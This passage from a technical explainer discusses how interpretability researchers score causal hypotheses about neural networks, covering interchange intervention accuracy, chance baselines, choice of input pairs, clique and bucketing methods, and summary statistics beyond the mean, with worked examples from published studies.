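A search for the three most important connections keeps P, Q and R. Together they contribute 16 on each template, so the ratio of means is 100%. But the circuit recovers 80% of the behaviour on template 1 and 133% on template 2. It also gets the mechanism wrong on each template, because it includes a connection that does nothing there and omits S, whose effect matters on both templates but averages to zero.

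If the search could keep only one connection, it would choose R, which has the highest average. It would have chosen P for template 1 alone and Q for template 2 alone. The averaged circuit would therefore leave out each prompt's most important connection.

Even a circuit that scores well on each group separately may be a mixture of mechanisms. Rai and colleagues combined tasks that seem to use different mechanisms and searched for a single circuit using equal numbers of prompts from each task. These are the results for addition and entity binding in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with every circuit limited to 5% of the connections.

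| Prompts used to find the circuit | Baseline-adjusted faithfulness on addition | Baseline-adjusted faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Equal mixture | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixed circuit does at least as well on each task as the circuit for that task alone. Of its connections, 28% appear in both separate circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit and 2% in neither. It seems to be mostly two circuits joined together, so a researcher looking for a single procedure in it may not find one.

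This didn't happen with every method and pair of tasks. With a cruder estimate of importance, the mixed circuit for the same two tasks scored 0.71 on addition but only 0.08 on entity binding. Scoring the groups separately would have exposed the problem in that case.

Rai and colleagues propose grouping prompts by which connections matter on each prompt before searching for circuits. In the seven pairs that failed to transfer in either direction, the grouping largely separated the two variants without using their labels. In four of those seven, performance also divided clearly, with different circuits working on different variants. For the other pairs, the resulting circuits weren't consistently easier to tell apart than circuits from random groups of prompts.

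## What a middling interchange accuracy can mean

Errors can't cancel in interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), because no swap can score above 1 and make up for a failure elsewhere.

Scores that measure how far a swap moves the output have no such ceiling. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, studied distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns the directions in a network's activations that best match a high-level variable. On a movie-review task in a small Qwen model, swapping one learned direction just before the output moved the answer three times as far as replacing the whole input did. If one swap in three had this effect and the other two did nothing, the average movement would look perfect, though IIA would count one success and two failures.

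IIA also counts near misses as failures. Suppose a model's logit for "Mary" is 3 higher than its logit for "John", and a swap that should reverse the order only reduces the gap to 0.1. The swap has removed 97% of the difference, but it scores 0 because the model still answers "Mary". Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, prefer this stricter standard. They conclude from learned directions in GPT-2 with an IIA of at most 4.2% that the search had failed to find any relevant structure.

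A score near zero is fairly easy to interpret, but a score of 50% or 80% is not, because IIA doesn't show which pairs of inputs fail or how many of the successes are coincidences.

### Where the failures fall

Suppose 70% of inputs form a group in which every swap between two members gives the predicted output, and all other swaps fail. A random base and source both belong to this group with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, so the IIA is 0.49. A hypothesis that fails on a random 51% of pairs gets the same score.

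Suppose the inputs form two equal groups, and a swap succeeds exactly when the base and source belong to the same group. This happens for half of all pairs, so the IIA is 0.5. With four equal groups it would be 0.25, even though every input is interchangeable with a quarter of the dataset.

| Pattern of failures | IIA | Scores for individual bases |
|---|---|---|
| 70% of inputs interchangeable, all other swaps fail | 0.49 | 0.7 for 70% of bases, 0 for the rest |
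| Two equal groups, swaps fail only between them | 0.50 | 0.5 for every base |
| Failures at random on half of the pairs | 0.50 | About 0.5 for every base |

A researcher can identify the first pattern by listing the scores by base, but has to check which pairs succeed to tell the other two apart.

Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, found concentrated failures in Google's language model Gemma-2-2B-Instruct. Their prompts list ten events, such as John filling a cup with beer, and then ask who filled a certain container. The hypothesis is that the model finds the relevant event's position in the list and then retrieves the name at that position. The researchers took 512 prompts that the model answered correctly and tested pairs of them in both directions. Only 24% of pairs gave the predicted answer both ways.

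The prompts that worked well together mostly asked about the first three events or the last one. Prompts about the six events in between did much worse. If all ten positions were equally common, pairs drawn from the four good positions would be only 16% of the total, so the hypothesis could work very well at both ends of the list and still score 24% overall. A researcher who saw only the 24% might abandon the hypothesis.

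### Successes by coincidence

Li and colleagues also used a logic task whose correct answer is simple enough to calculate how often a swap should succeed by luck. Each input ends with a sequence of six items, and the answer depends on three conditions:

- o1 is true if the third and fifth items differ.
- o2 is true if the first and sixth items differ.
- o3 is true if the second and fourth items match.

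The answer is (o1 and o2) or o3, and each condition is true about half the time. The researchers trained GPT-2 small on the task until it was right 99.7% of the time, then kept only the inputs it answered correctly.

The first hypothesis was deliberately too coarse. Its only variable was the final answer, so swapping that variable should make the network give the source's answer on the base input. DAS found a nearly perfect alignment at the end of the prompt and a weaker one earlier in the prompt, at layer 7, with an IIA of about 0.78.

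To see what 0.78 might mean, we can calculate the IIA of some idealised swaps, assuming that the three conditions are independent and each is true exactly half the time. The answer is true whenever o3 is true, and also in a quarter of the remaining cases:

P(answer is true) = 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.625

A swap that changes nothing succeeds whenever the base and source happen to have the same answer:

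IIA of a swap that changes nothing = 0.625² + 0.375² ≈ 0.53

Next, suppose the swapped activations carry only o3. The network then combines the source's o3 with the base's value of (o1 and o2).

1. The base and source agree on (o1 and o2) with probability 0.25² + 0.75² = 0.625. The swap then always succeeds, because the only part of the calculation that could differ has come across from the source.
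2. They disagree with probability 0.375. If the source's o3 is true, the answer is true whatever (o1 and o2) is, so the swap succeeds by coincidence. If the source's o3 is false, the answer depends on (o1 and o2), and the network uses the wrong value. The swap therefore succeeds half the time.

IIA of a swap that carries only o3 = 0.625 × 1 + 0.375 × 0.5 ≈ 0.81

The same method gives the other rows of this table, all of which are calculations.

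| What the swap carries | IIA when base and source agree on (o1 and o2) | IIA when they differ | Overall IIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Only (o1 and o2) | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| Only o3 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.81 |
| The whole answer | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The reported accuracy of 0.78 is slightly below the 0.81 for a swap that carries only o3. So a location in the network with no information about o1 or o2 could still behave as if it represented the final answer in nearly four out of five swaps. DAS would tend to find such a location, because its training rewards any direction that often produces the right output.

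The score alone doesn't establish this explanation, because a swap that carried the whole answer on a random 53% of pairs and did nothing on the rest would also score 0.78. But two further results favour o3. When Li and colleagues searched for o3 itself, they found it at the same layer and position. They also found that the inputs split into two groups according to whether (o1 and o2) is true, with high IIA within each group and low IIA between them. The calculation predicts this split, and random failures wouldn't produce it.

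The evidence that the activations carry o3 is the high IIA in the group where (o1 and o2) is false. The answer in that group equals o3, so a swap that carries o3 would score 1, while one that carries nothing would score 0.5. When (o1 and o2) is true, the answer is always true, so a swap within that group would succeed even if it carried nothing.

The score also depends on whether a pair must succeed in both directions, as the Gemma test requires. For the swap that carries only o3, pairs that disagree on (o1 and o2) would pass this stricter test only if o3 were true for both inputs, which happens a quarter of the time. The share of successful pairs would be 0.625 + 0.375 × 0.25 ≈ 0.72, compared with an IIA of 0.81 for the same swaps.

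### How high a wrong hypothesis can score

Researchers usually can't calculate these baselines for a larger model from the task alone, but they can measure them. In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) studied how Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters, decides whether a price lies between two limits. They tested four hypotheses that would each solve the task perfectly, and for each one they compared the directions DAS had learned with random directions.

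The last column below shows how much of the gap between the random baseline and a perfect score of 1 the best IIA closes. It is calculated from the reported figures, which are rounded.

| What Alpaca represents under the hypothesis | Best IIA | Approximate IIA with random directions | Progress from baseline to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the price is above the lower limit | 0.90 | 0.50 | 80% |
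| Whether it is above the lower limit, and whether it is below the upper one | 0.86 | 0.50 | 72% |
| The midpoint between the limits | 0.70 | 0.60 | 25% |
| The two limits as a single interval | 0.72 | 0.60 | 30% |

Wu and colleagues accepted the first two hypotheses and rejected the last two. The rejected hypotheses' raw scores of 0.70 and 0.72 are only weak support, because random directions already reach about 0.60. They score that high because many of the swaps aren't supposed to change the answer. Each hypothesis's best IIA is also picked from many layers and positions, so even a poor hypothesis has many chances to score well. The accepted hypotheses score below 1 partly because Alpaca gets only 85% of the prices right.

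The researchers then ran DAS on a network of the same design with random weights, which got almost none of the prices right. The IIA still reached 69% at some positions. Always giving the most common answer would score 66%, and DAS had found directions that pushed the network towards "yes" or "no" without distinguishing between the two cases. On other checks, which included new price limits and different wording, these alignments fell to 0%, while those in the trained model mostly held up.

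An IIA of about 0.7 on a yes-or-no task may show very little unless it is compared with a baseline for the same task and pairs.

### How the choice of pairs moves the score

IIA is an average over pairs of inputs, and the researcher decides how to draw them. In the logic task, the swap that carries only o3 always succeeds on pairs that agree on (o1 and o2) and succeeds half the time on the rest. If *s* is the share of pairs that agree, and o3 is still true half the time:

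IIA = *s* + 0.5 × (1 − *s*) = 0.5 + 0.5*s*

Random pairs agree 62.5% of the time, which gives the IIA of 0.81. If 80% agreed instead, the IIA would be 0.90 with the same network, hypothesis and alignment.

A researcher could also keep only pairs in which the base and source have different answers. If the base's answer is false and the source's is true, the swap succeeds when the source's o3 is true, as it is for 80% of such sources. If the base's answer is true and the source's is false, the swap succeeds when the base's (o1 and o2) is false, as it is for 60% of such bases. The two directions are equally common, so the IIA is 0.70.

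| Pairs used in the test | Swap that carries nothing | Swap that carries only o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Random pairs | 0.53 | 0.81 |
| 80% agree on (o1 and o2) | 0.54 | 0.90 |
| None agree on (o1 and o2) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Base and source always have different answers | 0 | 0.70 |

The last row gives the clearest contrast because a swap that does nothing can no longer succeed. *Inference and Verbalization Functions During In-Context Learning* (2024) chooses pairs this way, so that the predicted output always differs from the original one. However, a test made up only of such pairs can't show whether a swap leaves the answer unchanged when it should. Swaps can also still succeed by coincidence. The swap that carries only o3 scores 0.70, even though it never transfers (o1 and o2).

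Balancing the data has a milder effect. In the shape-matching task from the definition of IIA, a swap that does nothing scored 0.56 when all inputs were equally likely. In *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) used a version of this task with the two answers balanced. They tested the wrong hypothesis that the network stores the identity of the first object and computes everything else in the final step. The learned alignments for this hypothesis scored between 0.49 and 0.55, so a score of 0.5 on this dataset is no evidence for a hypothesis.

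Filtering inputs by whether the model answers them correctly can matter more. In the price task, the hypothesis with both limits had a best IIA of 0.86 on ordinary inputs, 0.88 on inputs Alpaca got right and 0.71 on inputs it got wrong. Li and colleagues used only correctly answered inputs so that they wouldn't mistake the model's errors for failures of the hypothesis. This is sensible, but their score describes only those inputs.

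To compare two published scores, we therefore need to know that the pairs were drawn in the same way. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, fixes which source goes with each base, on the grounds that the source "defines the task to a large extent". This makes its scores comparable with each other, but a different fixed set of pairs could give different scores.

### Partial sums in the middle layers

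Coincidences are much rarer when a task has many possible answers. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) trained GPT-2 small to add three numbers from 1 to 10. They used DAS to test whether each of its 12 layers represents one of the numbers separately, the sum of two of them, or the sum of all three.

The researchers could locate each of the three numbers separately up to layer 4, but only the full sum by layer 11. In between, the hypotheses about single numbers and partial sums all had intermediate scores, which changed gradually from layer to layer. The two with the highest scores were that the layer holds the sum of the first two numbers and that it holds the third number separately. This fits the order in which GPT-2 processes the numbers, since at the second number it can use the first but not the third.

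The full-sum hypothesis scored 100% at every layer, but the network had not necessarily added the numbers in the first layer. Moving all three numbers across separately changes the answer just as moving their total does. Pîslar and colleagues call this hypothesis trivial because it doesn't specify the steps in between.

A hypothesis with an IIA of 70%, meaning that 70% of swaps succeed, might be mostly right or might be a completely misleading account of the network. The answer depends partly on how often a swap would succeed by chance. Suppose some swaps transfer exactly the value the hypothesis specifies and the rest have no effect. On the addition task, where the swapped value is the sum of the first two numbers, a swap with no effect succeeds only when the base and source already share that sum, which happens for 6.7% of random pairs. An IIA of 70% would then mean that about 68% of the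 swaps transferred the right value. On the logic task, where the baseline is 53%, it would mean that only 36% did.

Pîslar and colleagues conclude that the middle layers represent different quantities for different inputs, and they propose combining several high-level models to describe this. The intermediate scores alone don't show that the quantities differ, because a layer that held a blurred version of the partial sum for every input could also produce them.

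A researcher would learn more from the wrong answers themselves. In one of their examples, the base is 4 + 2 + 8 and the source is 3 + 9 + 7. If the network has added the first two numbers, moving their sum from the source should give 3 + 9 + 8 = 20. An answer of 14 would suggest that the swap had no effect, 13 that it moved only the first number, 21 that it moved only the second, and 19 that it moved the sum of all three. IIA scores all four answers as 0, although each points to a different mistake in the hypothesis.

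An answer of 14 would suggest that the swap had no effect. An answer of 13 would suggest that it transferred only the first number, 21 only the second, and 19 the whole sum. IIA scores all four as 0, although each points to a different mistake in the hypothesis.

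## Finding the inputs on which a hypothesis holds

A researcher can find where a hypothesis holds and where it fails by testing swaps between every pair of inputs. The results form a graph in which any group of inputs on which the hypothesis works appears as a tightly connected cluster.

### A graph of successful swaps

Each input is a node in a graph. For each pair of inputs, the researcher runs two interchange interventions, with each input serving once as the base and once as the source. An edge joins the pair if both interventions give the output that the hypothesis predicts. The graph's density is the share of possible edges it contains.

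A clique is a set of inputs in which every pair has an edge. Every swap within a clique comes out as predicted, so the hypothesis holds on those inputs, as far as swaps between them can show. Suppose again that the inputs form two equal groups and that swaps succeed only within a group. The graph is then two separate cliques, each with half the inputs. If the same number of edges were placed at random, the density would be the same, but there would be no large clique.

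### Word meanings and negation in BERT

*Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment* (Geiger, Richardson and Potts, 2020) uses this method on BERT, an early transformer language model. The dataset has 2,678 pairs of sentences that differ in one word, and the model has to decide whether the first sentence entails the second. For example, "some children are not holding plants" entails "some children are not holding flowers". Without "not", the entailment is reversed, so "some children are holding flowers" entails "some children are holding plants".

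The high-level model uses a single variable to record which of the two words is more general. This determines the answer, except that "not" reverses it. If BERT stores the variable at some location, replacing its value there with the opposite value from another example should flip the answer.

Testing every pair at one location takes about 7 million swaps, and the researchers had 36 candidate locations. They tried a random sample of swaps at each one and built the full graph only where the successes clustered most. Finding the largest clique in a graph of this size is impractical, so they removed poorly connected inputs one at a time until only a clique remained. They found separate cliques of 98, 63, 47 and 37 inputs. The largest covers 3.7% of the dataset, and the four together cover 9%.

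To see whether luck could explain this, they considered a graph in which each edge exists with probability 0.5:

expected number of cliques with *k* inputs = (number of ways to choose *k* inputs) × 0.5^(*k*(*k* − 1)/2)

With 2,678 inputs, this falls below 1 at *k* = 18 and is less than one in a hundred million for *k* above 20. Random outputs therefore do not explain a clique of 98.

Large cliques could also appear if the location plays no part in the task, so that swaps there have no effect. Every swap between two examples with the same word relation would then succeed, because the answer shouldn't change. Exactly half of the examples have each relation, so if BERT answered them all correctly, the graph would contain two cliques of 1,339 inputs. Geiger and colleagues guarded against this by requiring each clique to contain both relations, so that some of its successful swaps must have changed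 the answer.

The largest clique involves only 13 of the dataset's 69 more specific words. The researchers took this as a sign that the clique is a coherent region of meaning and not a random sample. It might also mean that the location represents the relation differently depending on the words. They didn't conclude that the hypothesis fails on the other inputs, because their search could have missed larger cliques and BERT might store the variable in different places for different inputs.

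In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) used the size of the largest clique as a score. They sampled 1,000 correctly answered examples from a harder entailment task and tested all one million ordered pairs. A clique counted only if it contained at least one swap that should change the answer. BERT, which got 88% of the test examples right, had much larger cliques than an older type of network that got 46% right. The researchers said their account of BERT applied only to the inputs in the clique.

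The score has a serious weakness because a single failed swap breaks a clique. Pîslar and colleagues later described the score as "too rigid". Suppose a hypothesis predicted 99% of swaps correctly on the 2,678 entailment examples, with the failures scattered at random. The largest clique would almost certainly have no more than about 310 inputs, or 12% of the dataset. So a hypothesis can be almost always right even when its largest clique is small.

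### Giving different inputs different explanations

Pîslar and colleagues made two changes. They allowed a group to contain some failures, and they let different groups have different high-level models.

In these graphs, the edge between two inputs has a weight of 1 if the swaps succeed in both directions, 0.5 if only one succeeds and 0 if neither does. A group's interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the average weight of the edges within it. For each candidate model, the search starts with the best-connected inputs and adds others while the IIA stays above a chosen threshold. It assigns the largest resulting group to the model that produced it, then repeats on the remaining inputs.

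Any inputs left over go to the trivial model, which is always right because it specifies no intermediate steps. The strength of the combined hypothesis is the share of inputs that get a more informative model:

strength = 1 − (inputs assigned to the trivial model) / (all inputs)

For example, suppose a network adds three numbers, X, Y and Z, each from 1 to 10. A hypothesis might claim that the network computes X + Y first if X is at most 3, and Y + Z first if X is 4, 5 or 6. If the hypothesis makes no claim about larger values of X, its strength is 60%.

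Increasing strength usually reduces faithfulness, as measured by IIA. Assigning every input to the trivial model gives an IIA of 100% and a strength of zero, while assigning every input to one informative model gives a strength of 100% but usually a lower IIA. The threshold sets the balance between strength and faithfulness.

Their clearest results come from a GPT-2 small model they trained to evaluate logical expressions such as "not (not X and Y)". Each expression has three places where a "not" may appear, an "and" or an "or", and truth values for X and Y, which makes 64 possible inputs. They tested hypotheses about what layer 10 represents, including whether a "not" comes directly before X (the negation flag), the value of X after any such negation (the inner value), and its value after any outer negation as well (the outer value).

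The last column of this table gives a baseline that follows from the task alone.

| Hypotheses | Inputs covered with every swap correct | Most that swaps with no effect could cover |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of the three alone | 50% or less | 50% |
| Negation flag and inner value | 75% | 75% |
| Negation flag and outer value | 88% | 75% |

The baseline for the second row is 75%, because a swap with no effect always passes within two groups that together contain 48 of the 64 inputs. The first group is the 32 inputs where the inner value is true, so swapping that value between any two of them should change nothing. The second group is the 16 other inputs that have a "not" before X. They all share the same negation flag, so swapping the flag between them should change nothing either.

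The jump from 50% to 75% therefore gives no evidence by itself that layer 10 represents either quantity. The 88% is better evidence, because swaps with no effect couldn't produce it if each hypothesis gets one group.

At a threshold of 0.8, combining models no longer helps, because each hypothesis alone already covers every input. This threshold is fairly low, since swaps with no effect would give an IIA of about 75% over all 64 inputs for any of these three hypotheses.

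The scores also leave out swaps between groups. If the 48 covered inputs form groups of 32 and 16, "perfect on 75% of inputs" would describe only the swaps within those groups, which involve 31% of all pairs.

### Sorting inputs into buckets

A list of inputs on which a hypothesis works is more useful if a researcher can say what those inputs have in common. The bucketing method of Li and colleagues groups inputs into buckets within which nearly all swaps come out as predicted, and adds a step for identifying what the inputs have in common.

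1. Choose a task and keep only the inputs that the model answers correctly.
2. Choose a high-level variable and find activations that seem to represent it, for example with DAS.
3. Test every pair of inputs, build the graph and search for a group with a density of at least 0.98. Set this bucket aside and search the remaining inputs for another. The inputs left at the end form the remainder.
4. Train a classifier to predict which bucket an input belongs to, then apply it to new inputs.

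The search in the third step runs once from each of the ten best-connected inputs. Each run repeatedly adds the input that keeps the density highest, and stops when adding any remaining input would take the density below 0.98. The search keeps the largest group from the ten runs.

The 24% from Gemma's entity-binding task, which was to recall who filled which container, is the density of such a graph. Its bucket consisted mostly of the prompts about the two ends of the list. The researchers trained two classifiers to pick out such prompts. One used only the event's position, and the other used features from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations down into many components, only a few of which are active at once.

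| How the classifier chooses prompts | IIA among the chosen prompts | Density |
|---|---|---|
| Event is first, second, third or last | 90% | 81% |
| Internal features | 98% | 97% |

The position rule's density is lower than its IIA because an edge requires success in both directions. If failures in the two directions were independent, an IIA of 90% would give a density of 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%, which matches the density observed here. The internal features do better than the position rule, so the event's position explains most of the boundary but not all of it.

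The factual-recall task comes from *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark that tests whether a method can change one fact about something without changing others. Li and colleagues looked for directions in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that represent the language people speak in a city. They used a version of DAS that also trains the directions to leave other facts about the city unchanged, such as its country and time zone. On held-out data, the IIA was only 14.3%. Bucketing produced one group of mostly English-speaking cities and another of mostly Spanish-speaking cities, each with an IIA of about 98%. The remaining cities had a very low IIA. A classifier that used internal features reproduced this division with 90% accuracy.

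The method can also suggest new variables. In the logic task, the first round split the inputs by the value of (o1 and o2). The researchers then made (o1 and o2) a variable, found a weaker match for it in an earlier layer, and bucketed the inputs again. This time o1 was false throughout the main bucket, so they separated o1 from o2. They concluded that the network computes (o1 and o2) or o3, not the equivalent formula (o1 or o3) and (o2 or o3).

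### High scores by construction

Choosing inputs because their swaps succeed is bound to produce a group with a high score. In a random graph with the same size and density as the entity-binding graph (512 inputs and 24%), we would expect about 170 cliques of seven inputs, each with an IIA of 100% by chance.

The search also determines roughly what the score will be. Suppose 99 inputs form a clique and the next candidate fails with all of them. Adding it leaves 4,851 of 4,950 possible edges, or exactly 98%, so the search may still accept it. Because the search keeps adding inputs until another would take the score below the threshold, a bucket's score will often end up close to that threshold. The 98% for the English and Spanish buckets is therefore largely a consequence of the 0.98 setting. The number of inputs in each bucket and what they have in common are more informative.

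A high score within a bucket should therefore be reported with the share of inputs the bucket contains. If a bucket contains a fraction *f* of the inputs, its edges make up about 0.98 × *f*² of all possible edges. This can't exceed the graph's overall density, which is 24% for the entity-binding graph, so the bucket can contain at most 49% of the prompts. A classifier's score should also be reported with the share of inputs it selects, since a stricter rule might raise the IIA just by leaving out borderline prompts.

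Classifying new inputs largely solves the problem of groups that exist only because certain swaps happened to succeed. A classifier could not predict which new prompts belonged to such a group, so the IIA among the prompts it picked would fall back towards the overall level. An IIA of 98% among prompts picked by a classifier is therefore good evidence that the entity-binding boundary is real.

But the new prompts came from the same templates and lists of names as the old ones. The benchmark by Huang and colleagues has two stricter tests. One holds back a quarter of the cities or other entities for the final test, and the other holds back a quarter of the prompt templates. Testing a bucket on new templates would be particularly useful, since language models can use different circuits when the wording changes.

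The classifier also can't correct for the first step, which removes inputs that the model gets wrong. Huang and colleagues also exclude these inputs, because they want to explain why models succeed and because methods might handle wrong predictions differently. Excluding them makes little difference when accuracy is above 98%, as it was on the entity-binding and logic tasks. It matters more on harder tasks, because someone applying the classifier to a new input without a known answer can't tell whether the first step would have removed it.

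The bucket boundaries also depend on the search. Suppose input A can exchange activations with B, and B with C, but A can't with C. B could then be grouped with either, depending on where the search starts. Since the search removes each bucket's inputs from the graph, an arbitrary choice in the first bucket affects the second. A greedy search can miss the largest group, so a bucket's size is only a lower bound on how widely the hypothesis holds.

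Li and colleagues acknowledge that they studied fairly simple tasks, mostly with hypotheses about one variable, and that large buckets may be hard to find in more complex settings. Two inputs have an edge between them only if the swaps succeed for every variable in both directions. If a hypothesis has three variables and each swap succeeds 95% of the time, independently of the others, only 0.95⁶, or about 74%, of pairs will have an edge. The number of swaps also grows with the square of the number of inputs.

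### Buckets whose inputs share an answer

High IIA within the two language buckets doesn't show that the learned directions represent language. If the base and source are both English-speaking cities, moving the language from one to the other should leave the answer as "English", so a swap that has no effect would also pass.

Swaps with no effect would produce much the same graph. Each language would form its own clique, and every swap between languages would fail. The search would find the languages with the most inputs first and leave the rest mixed together, as it did here. The classifier can't rule out that the swaps have no effect, because it may recognise the language of the city from activations that the swap never changes.

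Some evidence suggests that the swaps had an effect. The overall IIA was 14.3%, while the density of the graph was about 10%. If both figures describe similar pairs, some swaps must have succeeded one way but not the other, whereas a swap with no effect would succeed or fail both ways. Li and colleagues suggest that the directions preserve only coarse groups of languages. Reporting the IIA for pairs with different languages would test more directly whether the swaps had an effect.

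Huang and colleagues' benchmark scores the two kinds of test separately, as the share of swaps that give the target fact its source value and the share that leave other facts unchanged. But the overall score is the average of the two. If the target fact's base and source values always differ, a swap that does nothing scores 0% on the first test and 100% on the second, so its overall score is 50%.

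The second round on the logic task has the same weakness. The variable under test was (o1 and o2), which is always false when o1 is false, so swaps within the main bucket should never change the answer. A separate search for o1 found it at the same location, which is better evidence.

A wrong hypothesis can also look right in a bucket whose swaps do change the answer. *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability*, a post on LessWrong, imagines a computation with two inputs that are always equal, only one of which affects the output. A high-level model in which the output depends on the other input can still pass as a valid description, and the mistake shows only when the inputs differ. Similarly, in the logic task's first bucket, activations that carry only o3 seem to carry the whole answer.

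A commenter on the post suggested that an explanation should state the condition under which it holds, such as "the two inputs are equal". The post's author agreed that this would be enough for correct predictions, but not that it would make the explanation a good account of the mechanism. With the condition stated, researchers at least know where to look for a failure. They can keep the same hypothesis, test it on inputs that don't meet the condition, and check which of the competing quantities the network follows.

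### Explaining the inputs outside the bucket

For entity binding, failures of the position hypothesis had led to a better hypothesis before the bucketing study. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) located these failures by testing each list position separately. In the middle of a 20-item list, the position hypothesis explained only about 20% of the model's behaviour. They proposed two additional mechanisms and designed pairs of prompts for which each mechanism predicts a different answer.

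In one example's base prompt, Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Tim loves. In the source prompt, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Ann loves. The researchers replace the activation at the base prompt's last word with the one from the source prompt's last word.

| What the model uses from the source | Answer after the swap |
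|---|---|
| The position of the relevant statement (second) | jam |
| The name in the question (Ann) | ale |
| A pointer to the source's answer (pie) | pie |
| Nothing | tea |

As with the wrong sums on the addition task, the wrong answers show what information the swap transferred. Many of them were items close to the predicted position, which suggests that the model represents positions in the middle of the list imprecisely.

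Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined the three mechanisms into one formula. Position contributes a bell curve that is wider in the middle of the list, and the other two mechanisms each raise the score of a single item. The researchers compared the formula's predicted probabilities with those of a Gemma model after the swaps, using a similarity score on which 1 means identical. The combined formula scored 0.95. An exact version of the position hypothesis scored 0.44, which is lower than the 0.50 scored by assigning every item the same probability.

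This formula applies to the whole list, including the inputs that bucketing would leave in the remainder. But the 0.95 again describes averages, because the researchers averaged the model's probabilities over 150 swaps for each combination of predicted positions before fitting and scoring the formula. If the model answered "jam" with certainty on half of those swaps and "ale" on the other half, a formula that always gave each a probability of 50% would match the average perfectly without predicting the model's answer on any individual swap.

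## What to report besides the mean

The theory behind interchange interventions doesn't require anyone to average the results. Geiger and colleagues define how closely a high-level model approximates a network using three things that the researcher has to choose:

- a similarity measure, which compares the network's state after a swap with the state that the high-level model predicts
- a probability distribution over interventions, which sets how often each swap occurs in the test
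- a statistic, which turns all the resulting comparisons into one number

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the special case where the similarity is 1 for matching outputs and 0 otherwise, and the statistic is the mean. The general definition also allows the statistic to be a median, a percentile or a maximum.

The choice of statistic matters in one of their examples, where a detailed model adds two whole numbers and a simpler model works only in tens. For 27 + 15, the simpler model adds 20 and 10 to get 30, but the true sum of 42 rounds down to 40. The simpler model is 10 too low whenever the last digits add up to 10 or more, and is otherwise right. This happens for 45 of the 100 possible pairs of last digits, so the mean error is 4.5, although every individual error is either 0 or 10. The median error is 0, and the 95th percentile and the maximum are both 10.

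### Averages and maxima

In *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019) start with the largest error over all allowed interventions and contexts, where a context is whatever the model takes as given from outside. In an interchange test, we can treat the base input as the context. Unlike a mean error of 0.1, a maximum error of 0.1 then guarantees that no prediction is off by more than 0.1.

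They also define scores that combine the two. One averages the error over contexts for each intervention, then takes the highest average. Suppose a researcher swaps activations from each of 100 sources into each of 100 bases, and one source gives the wrong output on every base. Only 1% of the swaps fail, but the worst source has a failure rate of 100%. If one base instead fails with every source, the overall failure rate is still 1%, but each source fails on just that base, so the worst source also has a failure rate of 1%. To detect a bad base, the researcher has to average over sources for each base and report the worst base.

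Another of their scores is the probability that the error exceeds a chosen size, again for the worst intervention. It suits someone who cares about serious errors and doesn't mind small ones.

Beckers and colleagues also give a reason not to insist on the maximum. Simplified models are often meant to leave out rare cases, as when physicists apply the ideal gas law only to gases in equilibrium. Similarly, someone who sets a room to 70°F doesn't expect the heater to overheat one corner and freeze the rest, even if the average comes out right. Beckers and colleagues therefore propose averaging the error over the ways of carrying out each high-level intervention, weighted by how likely they are, and then reporting the largest of these averages.

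For an interchange test, this would mean averaging over all the sources that give a variable the same value. If 90% of sources set the variable to "true" and their swaps always succeed, while the other 10% set it to "false" and their swaps always fail, the IIA is 90% but the score for the worst value is 0%. For a yes-or-no variable, reporting both averages adds only one number. The weights still need a justification. Someone testing whether a network behaves differently in unusual situations can't give those situations a low weight just because they are unusual.

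### Three hypotheses with the same mean

Suppose we test three hypotheses on the same 100 prompts. Each hypothesis implies that certain swaps are harmless, and we record how much those swaps change the loss on each prompt. For simplicity, suppose every swap on a given prompt has the same effect.

- Under hypothesis A, every change is within 0.02 of zero.
- Under hypothesis B, the loss falls by 0.1 on 90 prompts and rises by 0.9 on the other 10.
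- Under hypothesis C, the loss rises by 1 on half of the prompts and falls by 1 on the other half.

The mean change is zero each time, so all three hypotheses recover 100% of the loss.

| Summary of the changes | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean absolute change | 0.02 or less | 0.18 | 1 |
| Standard deviation | 0.02 or less | 0.3 | 1 |
| 95th percentile | 0.02 or less | 0.9 | 1 |
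| Mean of the worst tenth | 0.02 or less | 0.9 | 1 |
| Share of prompts that change by 0.5 or more | 0% | 10% | 100% |

The mean absolute change is enough to separate the three hypotheses, but it doesn't show how B's changes are spread across prompts. B's value of 0.18 could mean that every prompt changed by 0.18, but most changed by 0.1 and a few by 0.9. The mean over the worst tenth of prompts shows how large those few changes are.

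These summaries can also disagree about which hypothesis is better. Suppose a fourth hypothesis, D, raises the loss by 0.3 on half of the prompts and lowers it by 0.3 on the rest. B and D have the same mean and standard deviation. B has the smaller mean absolute change (0.18 against 0.3), but D has the smaller increase in loss on the worst tenth of prompts (0.3 against 0.9). A researcher who picks the statistic after seeing the results can make either hypothesis look better, so choosing it in advance is better.

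Percentiles can also hide failures. If the loss rises by 2.4 on four prompts and falls by 0.1 on the other 96, the mean change is still zero. The failures make up less than 5% of the prompts, so the 95th percentile is −0.1, which looks harmless. The mean of the worst tenth is 0.9, which does reflect the failures. But it is also 0.9 for B, so it can't distinguish ten moderate failures from four severe ones.

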